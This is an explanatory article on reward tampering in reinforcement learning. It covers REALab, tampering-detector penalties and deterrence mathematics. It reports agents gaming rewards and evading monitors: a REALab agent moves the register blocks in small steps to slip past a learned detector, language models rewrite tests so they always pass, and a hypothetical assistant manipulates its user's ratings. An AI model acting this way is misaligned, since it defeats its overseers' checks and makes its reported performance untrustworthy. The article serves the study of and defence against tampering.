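# Penalties for Detected Tampering in Reinforcement Learning

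## What is reward tampering?

Reward tampering is interference by a reinforcement learning agent with the process that produces or delivers its reward. As well as earning reward by doing the task its designers intended, an agent can sometimes earn it by changing its score, for instance by rewriting the program that computes the score or influencing the person who gives it. One natural defence is to train a detector for tampering and subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the detector fires. *REALab* (2020), by Ramana Kumar and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, contains a mathematical model of tampering, a simulated world for experiments on it, and a short statement of what this defence would need to work.

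Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that chooses actions, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) to make actions that led to high reward more likely. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for the starting state, a transition function that gives the probabilities of the next state from the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

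In an MDP, the reward function is outside the world the agent acts in. If the function returns 3, the agent receives 3, and no action can change that. Kumar's team calls this assumption secure feedback. It can fail even in a video game. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code through particular sequences of moves. A capable enough agent could use the bug to set its own score. The assumption is even less reliable outside games, where the reward comes from a program on some nearby computer or from a person, and the agent's actions may affect either one.

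### Feedback that the agent can corrupt

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020), the companion paper to *REALab*, uses the standard example of an automated personal assistant. Its designers want it to be useful, so they regularly ask the user how satisfied she is and train the assistant to raise her ratings. Over time, the assistant may learn behaviour that changes the user herself. She may develop a habit of giving high ratings, or preferences simple enough to satisfy without much work. Her ratings then rise even though the assistant is no more useful than before.

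To describe such cases the two papers replace the MDP with a corrupt feedback MDP. One step of it runs as follows.

1. The world is in state S. The agent takes an action A and also submits a query K to its supervisor. For the assistant, the query might amount to "how good was this reply?"
2. The supervisor issues the true feedback, D = δ(S, K). The feedback function δ is the supervisor's rule for answering queries.
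3. The action moves the world to a new state, S′.
4. The agent receives the observed feedback, c(S′, K, D). Here c is the corruption function, and it stands for everything that can happen to the feedback on its way to the learning algorithm.

Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the query is the action taken, the feedback is the reward for that action, and c passes D on unchanged. More generally, the query lets a supervisor give feedback on actions other than the one the agent has just taken, which some defences against tampering depend on.

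The corruption function c depends on S′, the state after the action, so an agent doesn't need to edit c. It only has to steer the world into a state where c distorts the feedback in its favour, such as one in which the user has become easy to please. In the assistant's case, true feedback has to mean the rating the user would have given if the assistant had not influenced her, and nobody records that rating. The model also includes a separate reward function r for the intended task. Researchers judge the agent by the total of r, whatever feedback it observed.

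Uesato and colleagues consider the simplest kind of corruption, which adds a fixed amount to the feedback in certain states. Suppose that the true feedback is 8 points for an honest reply and 3 for a manipulative one, and that the manipulative reply has an even chance of putting the user into a generous mood that adds a bonus. An agent that looks one step ahead compares 8 with 3 plus half the bonus, so it prefers manipulation once the bonus exceeds 10. In general, such an agent prefers tampering when the bonus exceeds the gap in true feedback divided by the extra probability of reaching the corrupted state. The true feedback doesn't limit the size of the bonus, so a large enough bonus can outweigh any difference in real quality.

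In such stories, the designers supplied δ, but the agent maximised δ after it had passed through c. The learning algorithm worked correctly, but on the wrong signal. People often respond that the agent merely maximised the reward function it was given. When Kumar, Uesato and colleagues announced the two papers on the forum LessWrong, they wrote that this response typically assumes the wrong framing.

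An agent may be unable to work out for itself which of its rewards are corrupt. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studied this problem in a corrupt reward MDP, a model that the 2020 papers later extended with queries and other kinds of feedback. In its example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and yields the maximum reading. The fault is obvious to a person, but the robot would observe exactly the same numbers in a second world where every true reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, is flipped (0.9 becomes 0.1) and the corruption is adjusted to match. In that world, the shower might be good and baking cakes might be the corrupted activity. Because the robot's experience is identical in both worlds, it behaves identically in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds over t steps add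 up to exactly t, so the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other.

Everitt and colleagues derived a "no free lunch" theorem from this. Regret is the amount by which an agent falls short of an ideal agent that knows which world it is in. If every true reward function and every corruption is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The theorem assumes complete ignorance, while designers usually know something about how their sensors fail. It still gives a reason to want a tampering detector, because an agent cannot tell from the observed reward alone that the reward is corrupt, and a detector is one way to add information from another source.

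### Tampering and gaming

Feedback has to be accurate as well as secure, meaning that what the supervisor issues expresses the intended task. Tampering is a failure of security. Exploiting feedback that arrives intact but was badly specified is usually called reward gaming or specification gaming.

In the best-known case of gaming, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained an agent in 2016 on a boat-racing game whose score came partly from hitting targets along the course. The agent found a small lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, so it got a high score while losing every race. The score was a poor measure of winning, but the agent hadn't changed the code that computed it. A DeepMind post on specification gaming compares this kind of behavior to a student copying another's homework to get the right answers. Tampering would be like a student breaking into the school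 office and changing the grade.

The line between gaming and tampering is harder to draw for the assistant. If it gives confident wrong answers and the user, whose standards have not changed, rates them highly, that is gaming. If months of flattery lead her to rate everything highly, that is tampering, because the source of the feedback has changed. How to classify cases in between depends partly on how much of the user's psychology counts as part of the feedback process. In 2017, Everitt and colleagues grouped both kinds of failure under "corruption". By 2021 they had separated them, defining reward tampering as inappropriate influence on the reward process itself and explicitly excluding gaming.

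*AI Finds A Way* (2026) draws a similar distinction between unintended ways of getting reward that come from flawed reward signals and those that come from learning environments with too few constraints, though it concedes that the boundary is fuzzy. A flawed signal generally calls for a new reward, while a loose environment calls for fixing bugs or enforcing rules that the designers had left implicit. The distinction also matters for detection, because a detector built to catch interference with the scorer may miss a boat that earns reward by going in circles.

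Much of the recent work on language models uses "reward hacking" to cover reward tampering as well. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) lists reward tampering among the synonyms and closely related terms for reward hacking, but also places it, along with the rewriting of tests, in one of four classes of reward hacking. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) uses the broad term for what is plainly tampering. The researchers give a language model an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the test that checks its answer in another, and the model can edit both. The training reward is 1 if the test passes. The researchers separately check whether the answer solves the original puzzle, but don't use that result in training. They count a run as reward hacking when the test passes but the answer is wrong. One trained model did this by making the test always return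 "true", and another by changing the puzzle's target to a number it could reach.

So a rate of "reward hacking" can mean several things. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language model evaluation, warns against combining the different mechanisms into a single figure. The same applies to detection rates, because a monitor may catch nearly all of a mixed collection of hacks and still miss most of the tampering in it.

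### A world where the reward is an object

The REALab platform implements the corrupt feedback MDP in a simulated three-dimensional world that the agent sees in the first person. In the task that Uesato and colleagues use most, the agent moves around a large room collecting small apples worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 points lies behind a door, which opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small ones first.

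Most simulators pass the reward straight to the learning algorithm. In REALab, a feedback provider, which plays the part of the supervisor, works out the feedback and writes it to a register, and the agent's learning algorithm reads it from there. The register is a physical object in the room, made of two blocks, a base and an offset, and the distance between them is the reward. If the agent pushes or throws one of the blocks, it changes its own reward. Moving the offset block corrupts the reading for the next time step, while moving the base block corrupts all later readings.

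In this world, the agent tampers using the same movements it uses to fetch apples, and the designers do not have to list in advance the ways it might tamper. The blocks are therefore a fair, though very simple, model of the assistant, which can influence its user only through the replies it is supposed to write anyway.

The platform also has meters, instruments that report facts about the simulated world. *REALab* considers a hypothetical detection meter that would report accurately whether tampering had occurred, though probably only for a limited number of queries. It is useful to keep in mind as the best possible detector.

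Unlike the assistant's designers, the experimenters can see both what the feedback provider wrote and what the agent read. The two differ slightly even when nobody touches the blocks, because the simulated physics is noisy, so Uesato and colleagues count an episode as tampering only if the difference exceeds 10 at any point. This measure does not separate deliberate tampering from accidental changes. An agent that learned directly from the true rewards, and so had nothing to gain from touching the blocks, still crossed the threshold in 6% of episodes.

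### Missed detections and false alarms

A detector cannot make that comparison. It labels behaviour as tampering or not based on what the agent did or on the state of the world afterwards. It can fail to flag tampering (a missed detection) or flag honest behaviour (a false alarm).

False alarms and missed cases are both common in practice. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of advanced AI models, describes searching its own records for cheating in the broad sense. It checked suspiciously high scores by hand and had a language model read through the runs. Both methods raised so many false alarms that METR used them only to pick out runs for people to review. On one set of runs, the two methods together found five real cases. The language model missed one of these and the search through high scores missed two, and the count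 leaves out any cases that both methods missed. METR describes its monitor as crude and thinks a much better one may be feasible. It was also sometimes hard to decide what counted as cheating. In many runs of one task, the model tried to read an answer key that did not exist, and METR counted this as cheating but was unsure whether it was.

When the detector's output feeds into the reward, a false alarm penalizes the agent for honest work, which makes it worse at the task or more timid. A missed detection lets the agent keep the reward it gained by tampering, and training pushes the agent towards whatever earns more reward. Uesato and colleagues therefore think that a detector with no missed detections should be enough to prevent tampering, and that an agent that finds any way around an imperfect detector has an incentive to use it.

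*REALab* therefore bases the defence on the assumption either that the detector covers every form of tampering or that human supervisors can detect tampering whenever they put in enough effort. The second assumption is weaker in one respect, since it allows the automatic detector to miss tampering that people can find. For the assistant, it would mean that someone who studied the user's ratings for long enough could always tell whether the user was pleased with the help or had only become easier to please.

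## How does a penalty for detected tampering work?

A designer who has a tampering detector can feed its output into the reward. At every step the agent then receives

new reward = task reward − λ × p

where p is the detector's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the agent is tampering, and λ (lambda) is a number that the designer chooses. With λ = 100, a step that looks entirely innocent costs the agent nothing, a step that the detector rates at 20% costs 20 points, and a step rated at 100% costs 100. The learning algorithm stays the same, and the designer is betting that tampering no longer earns the most.

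Uesato and colleagues built the penalty in this form for a test in REALab. A simpler scheme would subtract a fixed amount whenever p exceeded a threshold. The graded version gives the learning algorithm more feedback, because the reward improves a little every time p falls. The drawback is that the formula rewards the agent both for leaving the register blocks alone and for moving them in a way the detector rates as less suspicious, since either change lowers p.

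### Ending the episode

The penalty reaches the agent through the same channel as the reward. In the corrupt feedback MDP, the penalty changes the true feedback, but the agent still observes that feedback only after the corruption function has altered it. Suppose the agent has pushed the register's base block far enough to add 150 to every reading. The detector rates this as certain tampering, so the feedback provider writes −100, and the agent reads +50. Over another hundred steps, the agent collects 5,000 points even though the detector flags every step.

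For this reason, Uesato and colleagues also ended the episode whenever p exceeded 0.5. Even an agent that can use the register to turn a penalty into a bonus cannot use it to recover the lost steps. The final penalty may still be distorted, but the agent then benefits from the distortion once instead of a hundred times.

*REALab* suggests adding a register that the feedback provider would use to tell the agent to end the episode. On this platform, the agent can influence every component that carries feedback to it, so it could push this register around too. Outside a simulation, the same concern applies to the program that halts a training run, because ending the episode only helps if the agent cannot interfere with that program.

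### A network or a meter

*REALab* describes two ways to supply the detector. Uesato's team used one of them, training a neural network in advance and loading it into the feedback provider. The feedback provider receives the agent's first-person view of the room and readings from any registers the designer has connected to it. A network that works from this view depends on where the agent is looking. If the agent backs into a block while facing a wall, the picture may show very little.

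Kumar and his co-authors left the alternative, a detection meter, as a future possibility. The meter would measure the underlying state of the simulation, so it would detect a moved block whichever way the agent faced. It would write its result to a special register that the feedback provider could read but the agent could not. The agent could still corrupt the readings by acting on the world, so even a perfectly accurate meter would need some protection for its report.

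### Earlier detectors and penalties

Researchers penalised agents for forbidden behaviour before anyone tried it on tampering in REALab. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues wanted an agent to learn a video game without causing a single catastrophe, which they defined as anything a human overseer considered unacceptable under any circumstances. The overseer watched the game frame by frame. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the overseer sent a safe action to the game instead and replaced the agent's reward with a penalty. After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the overseer's decisions. The Blocker then oversaw the agent for another 12 to 24 hours, with the game running at full speed.

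They set the Blocker's threshold to avoid missed detections, accepting more false alarms. The threshold could start so low that the Blocker stopped a lot of harmless play, and then be raised until the agent could learn the game.

The researchers defined a catastrophe for each of three Atari games: moving the paddle to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With oversight from the person and then the Blocker, the agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every attempt to reach the bottom of the screen by an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for going there.

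Results were worse in Road Runner, where the player runs from a coyote. A player who dies at the right moment gets to repeat part of the first level, which earns more points than going on if the agent hasn't yet mastered the second level. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual form of this trick, and deaths were rare for a long time. After 16 million frames, they rose almost to the rate of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed the agent running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. The Blocker presumably missed this because that position looks unlike the rest of the game.

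Saunders and colleagues described the agent's exploration as a random search for inputs that fool the classifier. They spent 20 minutes correcting mislabeled frames among the 20,000 in the training data, then retrained the Blocker. Deaths fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 for an agent with no oversight. The agent was gaming the score rather than tampering with it, since the game counted the points as its rules prescribe. A tampering detector would face the same kind of search, because a missed detection would also earn the agent a lot of reward.

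Unlike a tampering penalty, the Blocker stops an action before it happens, so the agent never gets the reward from it. To see what the penalty does by itself, Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that were penalized but not blocked. In Pong and Road Runner, they made the penalty larger than the most the agent could earn in an episode, so that causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The agents that were only penalized caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but in all three games the rate seemed to settle above zero.

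In Pong, the agent kept attempting catastrophes because it forgot what it had learned about the forbidden zone. As it went on learning from games in which it stayed out of the zone, its network gradually lost the lesson and had to relearn it. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and three in ten. While learning continued, it attempted a catastrophe in roughly one episode in a hundred. The attempts stopped completely only when the researchers switched learning off and made the agent always take its most probable action. A large penalty can therefore make forbidden behaviour irrational without eliminating it. A penalty also cannot prevent the first offence, because this type of agent has to try an action, or something similar, before it can learn that the action is bad.

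Collecting labels was another difficulty. Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time needed by multiplying the seconds a person spends per observation, the number of observations per catastrophe, and the number of catastrophes the classifier has to see. For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. The figure is low because an untrained agent often enters the zone. Once the agent had learned to avoid it, it tried to enter only about once every 100,000 observations, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. The same problem arises in labelling tampering if the agent rarely tampers.

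Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, made up for the shortage of examples by generating them. They trained a model of how their simulated world behaves, used it to produce imaginary sequences of behaviour, and asked a user to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe. They included sequences that the current reward model rated very highly, because an agent would later exploit a high rating for bad behaviour. They also included sequences that the reward model rated very badly or was unsure about, and sequences that differed from everything the user had labelled so far.

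The learned reward has nearly the same form as the tampering penalty. A classifier estimates the probability that a step belongs to each class, and the reward is the sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by a fixed reward for its class. The unsafe class therefore contributes its probability times a low fixed reward, much as the penalty is p times −λ. Leike, Krueger and colleagues had proposed the general idea a year earlier in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). They hoped that a reward function learned from a user's feedback could punish any behaviour the user would not want, including cheating while unsupervised and disabling monitoring systems. They explicitly assumed that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough.

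In the clearest experiment by Reddy and colleagues, an agent had to reach a goal on a small two-dimensional map while avoiding a trap. The researchers trained it in the corner near the goal, far from the trap, then tested it from the opposite corner. The reward model trained on imaginary behaviour classified every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered the trap. Reward models trained only on agents' real behaviour in the training corner recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

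This is a good result, but the test conditions were favourable. The trap was a fixed region of a map, and the method could query any point on it. The simulated users labelled everything according to the true reward function, so they never made a mistake. A real tampering detector trained this way would need a world model that can simulate the relevant tampering and a person who can recognise it. Uesato and colleagues say that human intervention depends on the evaluator in the same way.

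An algorithm can also search for corrupt rewards without any labels. In *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) assumed that true rewards change smoothly between states, so that the true rewards of two states never differ by more than the distance between them under some distance measure. Any pair of observed rewards that breaks this rule must include a corrupt one. They also assumed that corrupt states break the rule more badly than any uncorrupted state does.

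The algorithm ranks the states by how badly they break the rule, then marks them as corrupt, starting with the worst, until it reaches one that doesn't conflict with any unmarked state. If the assumptions hold, it finds exactly the corrupt states. The distance measure gives the algorithm information that the rewards alone do not contain, so this result is consistent with the "no free lunch" theorem for corrupt rewards.

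One of the test worlds is a grid of 25 squares with a goal in one corner. The true reward is 10 at the goal and declines to 6 along the far edges. Two of the other corners display a corrupt reward of 11, although their true reward is 6. One of these corners has neighbours worth 7 and 6, so its displayed reward differs from theirs by 4 or 5 over a distance of 1. The algorithm marks the corner as corrupt and replaces the 11 with the lowest value that the uncorrupted states allow. The goal is four steps away and worth 10, so the corner must be worth at least 6, which in this case is its true reward.

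An ordinary agent in this world went to a corrupt corner, where its observed reward was 73 but its true reward was 48. An agent using the algorithm earned a true reward of 64, the same as an agent that could see the true rewards, though it needed about 1.8 times as many episodes to learn. In a second grid, the best route to the goal ran through corrupt squares, which broke an assumption behind the researchers' guarantee of an optimal policy. The agent using the algorithm still earned a true reward of 64, but it needed about twice as many episodes.

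Mancuso and colleagues remove the agent's gain from tampering instead of penalizing it, so nobody has to decide how large a penalty should be. The difficulty is the smoothness assumption, which suits a sensor that suddenly reports an absurd value. A personal assistant that makes its user slightly easier to please every week may produce no spike. The designer must also supply a distance measure that fits the scale of the true rewards, and for most real tasks the right measure isn't obvious.

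Roboticists still use negative rewards for behaviour that people have had to stop. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a method called RLIF, which gives the robot a negative reward at the moment a human operator takes over. The operator's own actions don't have to be close to optimal, but someone still has to notice that the robot is going wrong.

### When the penalty deters

Whether a penalty makes tampering unattractive depends on how much the agent can gain and how often the detector catches it. Suppose that honest work earns H points per episode on average. The agent can also tamper in various ways, or routes, which the letter i tells apart. Route i earns T_i if nobody detects it. The detector catches it with probability d_i, and the episode then ends with a total of −P. Here P stands for the whole loss on detection, including the fine set by λ. The average return from route i is

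(1 − d_i) × T_i − d_i × P

This is less than H only if

d_i > (T_i − H) / (T_i + P)

In REALab's apple-collecting task, agents trained on the true rewards earned 14.8 points per episode. Uesato and colleagues report that returns for an agent free to tamper were on a scale roughly 300 times larger. The example below therefore uses H = 15 and T = 4,500, with hypothetical detection rates and penalties.

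If detection ends the episode and leaves the agent with nothing (P = 0), the detector has to catch the tampering more than 99.7% of the time. A penalty of 100 points lowers the requirement only to 97.5%, even though it is much larger than the honest return of 15. With P = 4,500, the requirement drops to about 50%. In general, if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from tampering, a detector that catches the tampering half the time is enough.

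Saunders and colleagues followed a rule of this kind when they set the penalty above the highest return in the game. The rule is harder to apply to tampering because the designer must know in advance how much the agent could award itself. If the agent can raise the register ten times as far, so that T = 45,000, a penalty of 4,500 requires a detection rate of 91% instead of 50% to deter tampering.

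In some ways, the formula also makes the defence look more effective than it is. It assumes that detection wipes out everything the agent has collected, but an agent caught late may keep much of it. And it compares long-run averages, which an agent does not know if it is still learning or keeps forgetting.

### Average accuracy and false alarms

The condition applies to each route separately, so a high overall detection rate can be misleading. For example, an agent in REALab might be able to tamper by carrying a block across the room or by bumping into it backwards. Suppose the detector catches 99.9% of the carrying but only 10% of the bumping. If carrying makes up 99% of the tampering in the test data, the detector catches 99% overall. With P = 4,500, carrying returns about −4,490 on average, but bumping still returns 3,600, compared with 15 for honest work.

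The test data reflect how often each kind of tampering occurred at the time of collection. Training changes those proportions, because the agent stops carrying and does more bumping. The detector's accuracy on the agent's current behaviour then falls from 99% towards 10%, even though the detector has not changed.

If the detector never raised a false alarm, raising the penalty P to a little over 40,000 would be enough to deter bumping. But if the detector also fires in 1% of honest episodes, honest work averages 0.99 × 15 − 0.01 × P, so raising the penalty also lowers the average return from honest work. The table gives the average returns, rounded to whole points.

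| Penalty P | Honest work | Carrying a block | Bumping a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | −95 | 4,040 |
| 1,000 | 5 | −995 | 3,950 |
| 4,500 | −30 | −4,491 | 3,600 |
| 45,000 | −435 | −44,951 | −450 |

Bumping becomes worse than honest work when P reaches about 44,800. By then honest work averages about −430 points, while an agent that stands still in the corner earns 0, provided that standing still doesn't set off the detector. The penalty has therefore made standing still the best policy. Honest work already averages less than 0 once P exceeds 1,485.

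A penalty that deters a route and also leaves honest work worth doing exists only if the detector separates the two well enough. Write f for the false-alarm rate. Honest work beats doing nothing only if P is less than H × (1 − f) / f. Putting this limit together with the deterrence condition, after correcting the honest return for false alarms, gives

d_i / (1 − d_i) > (T_i / H) × f / (1 − f)

The odds that the detector fires on tampering must be more than T/H times the odds that it fires on honest work, and T/H is 300 here. If the detector raises false alarms in 1% of honest episodes, it must catch every route at least 75% of the time to deter tampering. To deter a route that it catches only 10% of the time, it must raise false alarms in no more than about one in 2,700 honest episodes.

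Very large penalties also cause problems for the learning algorithm. Saunders and colleagues could not use their usual rule in Space Invaders because the algorithm they chose for that game clipped every reward to +1 or −1, so no single penalty could outweigh the rest of the episode. They also warn that deep reinforcement learning will not always work well when one reward is vastly larger than the others.

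If the detector never catches a route, so that d_i = 0, the average return is T_i regardless of the penalty P. This can happen even when the measured detection rate is above zero. A trained network with fixed weights gives the same output each time it receives the same input, so a detector that catches 10% of bumps does not necessarily have a 10% chance of catching each one. It may flag every bump from one direction and none from the others, in which case the agent only has to learn which direction to avoid.

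## What happened when an agent was trained against a tampering detector?

In 2020, Uesato and colleagues trained an agent against a tampering detector in REALab. As far as they knew, theirs was the first experimental study of tampering incentives in neural network agents. The detector had caught every case of tampering by a test agent that had never been penalised for it. The agent trained against the detector tampered in 84% of its episodes, and the detector failed to stop it in more than half of those.

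### The agents and the detector

The agents played Unlock Door, the apple-collecting task described earlier. An episode counted as tampering if true and observed feedback differed by more than 10 points at any moment, regardless of how the gap arose. Many small changes would therefore count once they added up to more than 10 points, but an agent could add 9 points to every reading without being counted.

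The researchers trained two agents. The standard agent learned from the register. The secure-reward agent had the same blocks in its room but learned directly from the true rewards. Both used the deep reinforcement learning algorithm R2D2, with 80 copies of the agent collecting experience in parallel. Most agents in the study trained for eight hours, or roughly 100 million steps in total, but the standard agents trained for 24 hours.

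By the end of training, the standard agent tampered in 78% of episodes. Its true return was 1.0 points per episode, about the value of one small apple. The secure-reward agent earned 14.8 points per episode, the value of the large apple and almost five small ones. It disturbed the blocks enough to cross the tampering threshold in 6% of episodes.

The researchers collected recordings of behaviour from both kinds of agent, labelled as tampering or not, and used them to train a neural network as the detector. The network's estimate of the probability of tampering set the penalty, and the episode ended if the estimate passed the 0.5 cut-off.

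### Two encouraging checks

A detector trained on a few agents might learn only how those agents behave, so the researchers tested theirs on a standard agent that had contributed nothing to the training data. The detector caught every episode in which this agent tampered. It fired in 98% of all episodes, ending each of them.

The paper gives no false-alarm rate for this agent, and the two figures aren't enough to calculate one. If the held-out agent tampered in 78% of episodes, like the average standard agent, about a fifth of its episodes set off the detector without counting as tampering. Some of those alarms may have been correct, because ending the episode could have stopped the agent before the gap reached 10 points. The agent may instead have tampered in nearly every episode, since the tampering rates of standard agents varied by 20% from run to run.

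For the second check, the researchers added the detector and its penalty to an agent with secure rewards. Tampering fell from 6% of episodes to 2%, while the return barely changed, from 14.8 to 14.4. The detector ended no episodes early, so the drop in tampering presumably came from the graded part of the penalty.

The agent still crossed the tampering threshold in 2% of episodes, and the detector did not end any of them. An agent with secure rewards had no reason to tamper, so the penalty only had to discourage accidental tampering. The four-percentage-point improvement was also not much larger than the variation between runs, which was just under 3% for most agents.

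Still, a designer with only these results would have expected the penalty to work. If a detector catches all tampering and never interrupts honest work, the deterrence condition from the previous section holds for a penalty of any size.

### The agent finds a way past

The main test combined the detector with a reward that the agent could corrupt. The table shows the results, averaged over 5,000 episodes after each agent had finished learning.

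| Agent | Learned from | Episodes with tampering | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Register | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with detector penalty | Register | 84% | 1.2 |
| Secure-reward | True rewards | 6% | 14.8 |
| Secure-reward, with detector penalty | True rewards | 2% | 14.4 |

The penalty delayed tampering, but the agent eventually learned to get around the detector. According to Uesato and colleagues, the penalized agent turned back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, whereas the standard agent moved one block directly into position.

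The agent tampered without the detector ending the episode in 46% of all episodes, and tampered before the detector ended the episode in another 38%. The detector therefore caught about 45% of the episodes with tampering, compared with 100% for the held-out agent. The network and the room were the same in both cases. The difference was that the held-out agent had not learned under the penalty.

The experimenters knew this because they could compare the true feedback with what the agent read from the register. A designer relying on the detector would have seen it fire in 98% of the held-out agent's episodes and in somewhere between 38% and 54% of this agent's episodes, depending on how often it also fired when there was no tampering. The penalty would have seemed to cut tampering roughly in half, when in fact the rate was no lower than without it. (The rise from 78% to 84% is too small to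 show that the penalty made matters worse, given how much the standard agents varied.)

The measured detection rate of 45% also lets us estimate how large a penalty would have been needed to deter tampering. With the illustrative returns used earlier, 15 points for honest work and 4,500 for tampering, the loss on detection would have had to exceed about 5,400 points. But a penalty that large would also have given the agent more incentive to find movements the detector misses, so the detection rate would probably have fallen.

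Tampering was avoidable in this room. Even with no detector, agents that learned from the same kind of register by a different method, decoupled approval, tampered in as few as 6% of episodes.

### Why an accurate detector failed

The test on the held-out agent measured whether the detector could recognise tampering by a new but similar agent. The held-out agent came from a separate training run but learned under the same rewards as the standard agents in the detector's training data, so it had probably found much the same way of moving the blocks. Its training gave it no incentive to avoid the detector.

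Once the penalty was in force, the agent gained by switching to movements that the detector was bad at recognising, as in the earlier example of carrying and bumping. It could then try variations on those movements and keep the ones that the detector rated as even less suspicious. After enough rounds, the detector would underrate most of the agent's tampering.

Distributional shift occurs when a model receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. The shift here was worse than usual because training steered the agent towards unfamiliar behaviour that the detector mislabelled. Even if the detector correctly labelled 999 out of every 1,000 new ways of moving a block, an agent with 100 million steps of practice could find the remaining one.

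The same thing can happen without a tampering detector. In an Atari experiment, Leike and colleagues froze a fully trained reward model, which estimates how good the agent's behaviour is, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. During training, the agent's score according to the reward model rose, while its real score in the game fell sharply. An agent earns more reward by finding mistakes in a frozen reward model, just as it does with a frozen detector.

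The cut-off was one of at least two features of the REALab experiment that may have made the detector easier to beat. To keep an episode going, the agent only had to hold the estimated probability of tampering below 0.5, and pushing a block far enough could gain it more reward than the remaining penalty took away. The 46% figure doesn't distinguish tampering that the detector rated at 1% from tampering that it rated at 49%. There also seems to have been room for a lower cut-off, since the agent with secure rewards never triggered the one at 0.5. A threshold meant to miss nothing, like the one that Saunders and colleagues chose for the Blocker, might have caught more tampering in REALab, at least until the agent learned to stay below that threshold too.

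The training data may have been another weakness. Most of the tampering examples must have come from standard agents, and most of the honest ones from secure-reward agents. A network could do well on such data by recognising any habit that standard agents share, even one that has little to do with the blocks. It would then flag almost every standard agent and almost no secure-reward agents, as the trained detector did. A detector that responded only to large movements of the blocks would produce similar figures, so the results don't show which kind of detector it was. Testing on the held-out agent couldn't reveal whether the detector relied on a shared habit, because that agent was a standard agent too.

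### How far the result carries

One clear failure is enough to show that a detector with excellent results on held-out agents won't necessarily perform as well when its output affects the reward. It is much weaker evidence of how often or how badly such detectors fail.

The numbers come from two training runs. Averaging over thousands of episodes removes most of the chance variation within a run but not the differences between runs, so an average of 46% could come from one agent that usually evaded the detector and another that seldom did. Uesato and colleagues think the standard agents varied so much because their returns were roughly 300 times larger than normal, which made training unstable. The agent trained against the detector could reach similarly inflated rewards, so its figures may be just as uncertain. Even if its tampering rate were off by 20 percentage points, it would still be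 far above the secure-reward agent's 6%.

The researchers also tested only one learned detector, in one task. They report no agent trained against a learned detector in their second task, Seek-Avoid, in which the agent collects objects with positive rewards and avoids objects with negative ones. Standard agents tampered in that task too, in 68% of episodes, and earned 1.6 points compared with 14.1 for the secure-reward agent.

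Seek-Avoid offers indirect evidence about a perfect detector. Some agents in the study learned from approval, a score that a simulated supervisor gives each action for its overall consequences. For Seek-Avoid, the researchers trained this supervisor with a penalty based on the gap between true and observed reward, so the penalty covered every form of tampering. Agents that learned from its scores tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes, while agents that learned from a supervisor trained without the penalty tampered often.

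This fits the view that a detector that never misses tampering would be enough, though the test was an easy one. The agents maximised only their immediate approval, so they had little reason to set up chances to tamper later. The researchers also acknowledge that the penalised supervisor may simply have made tampering harder to discover.

An imperfect, fixed detector can also sometimes keep working when an agent is trained against it. In Pong, the Blocker built by Saunders and colleagues learned from a single agent's games, but it stopped every catastrophe by agents with different network designs and by one that used a different learning algorithm. It only had to recognise a paddle approaching the bottom of the screen, which a paddle can do in few ways. The agent in REALab has far more behaviours to try, because it can push, carry and throw the two blocks from any side.

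### Would retraining the detector have helped?

The detector in REALab didn't change while the agent learned. An obvious improvement is to keep labelling the agent's latest behaviour and retrain the detector on it, so that a trick for evading detection works only until the next update.

Work on learned rewards offers some support for this. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes agents trained on a reward predictor that learned from human feedback. When the researchers collected feedback only at the beginning of training, instead of throughout as they normally did, the predictor captured only part of the true reward, and the agents sometimes behaved bizarrely. One Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so its rallies were extremely long. The researchers concluded that human feedback generally has to continue while the agent learns. However,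 their agents could not interfere with the feedback, and no reward hundreds of times the normal size was available to them.

Saunders and colleagues likewise suggested that a person should resume overseeing the agent whenever its behaviour starts to change. Their Road Runner experiment comes closest to testing a retrained detector, but before retraining the Blocker they corrected errors in its existing labels, and they don't describe adding examples of the agent's new trick. The twentyfold fall in deaths therefore mainly shows that bad labels caused some of the Blocker's weakness. In preliminary experiments, an agent had also found different ways around a still earlier Blocker. Each version was better than the last, but none prevented every death.

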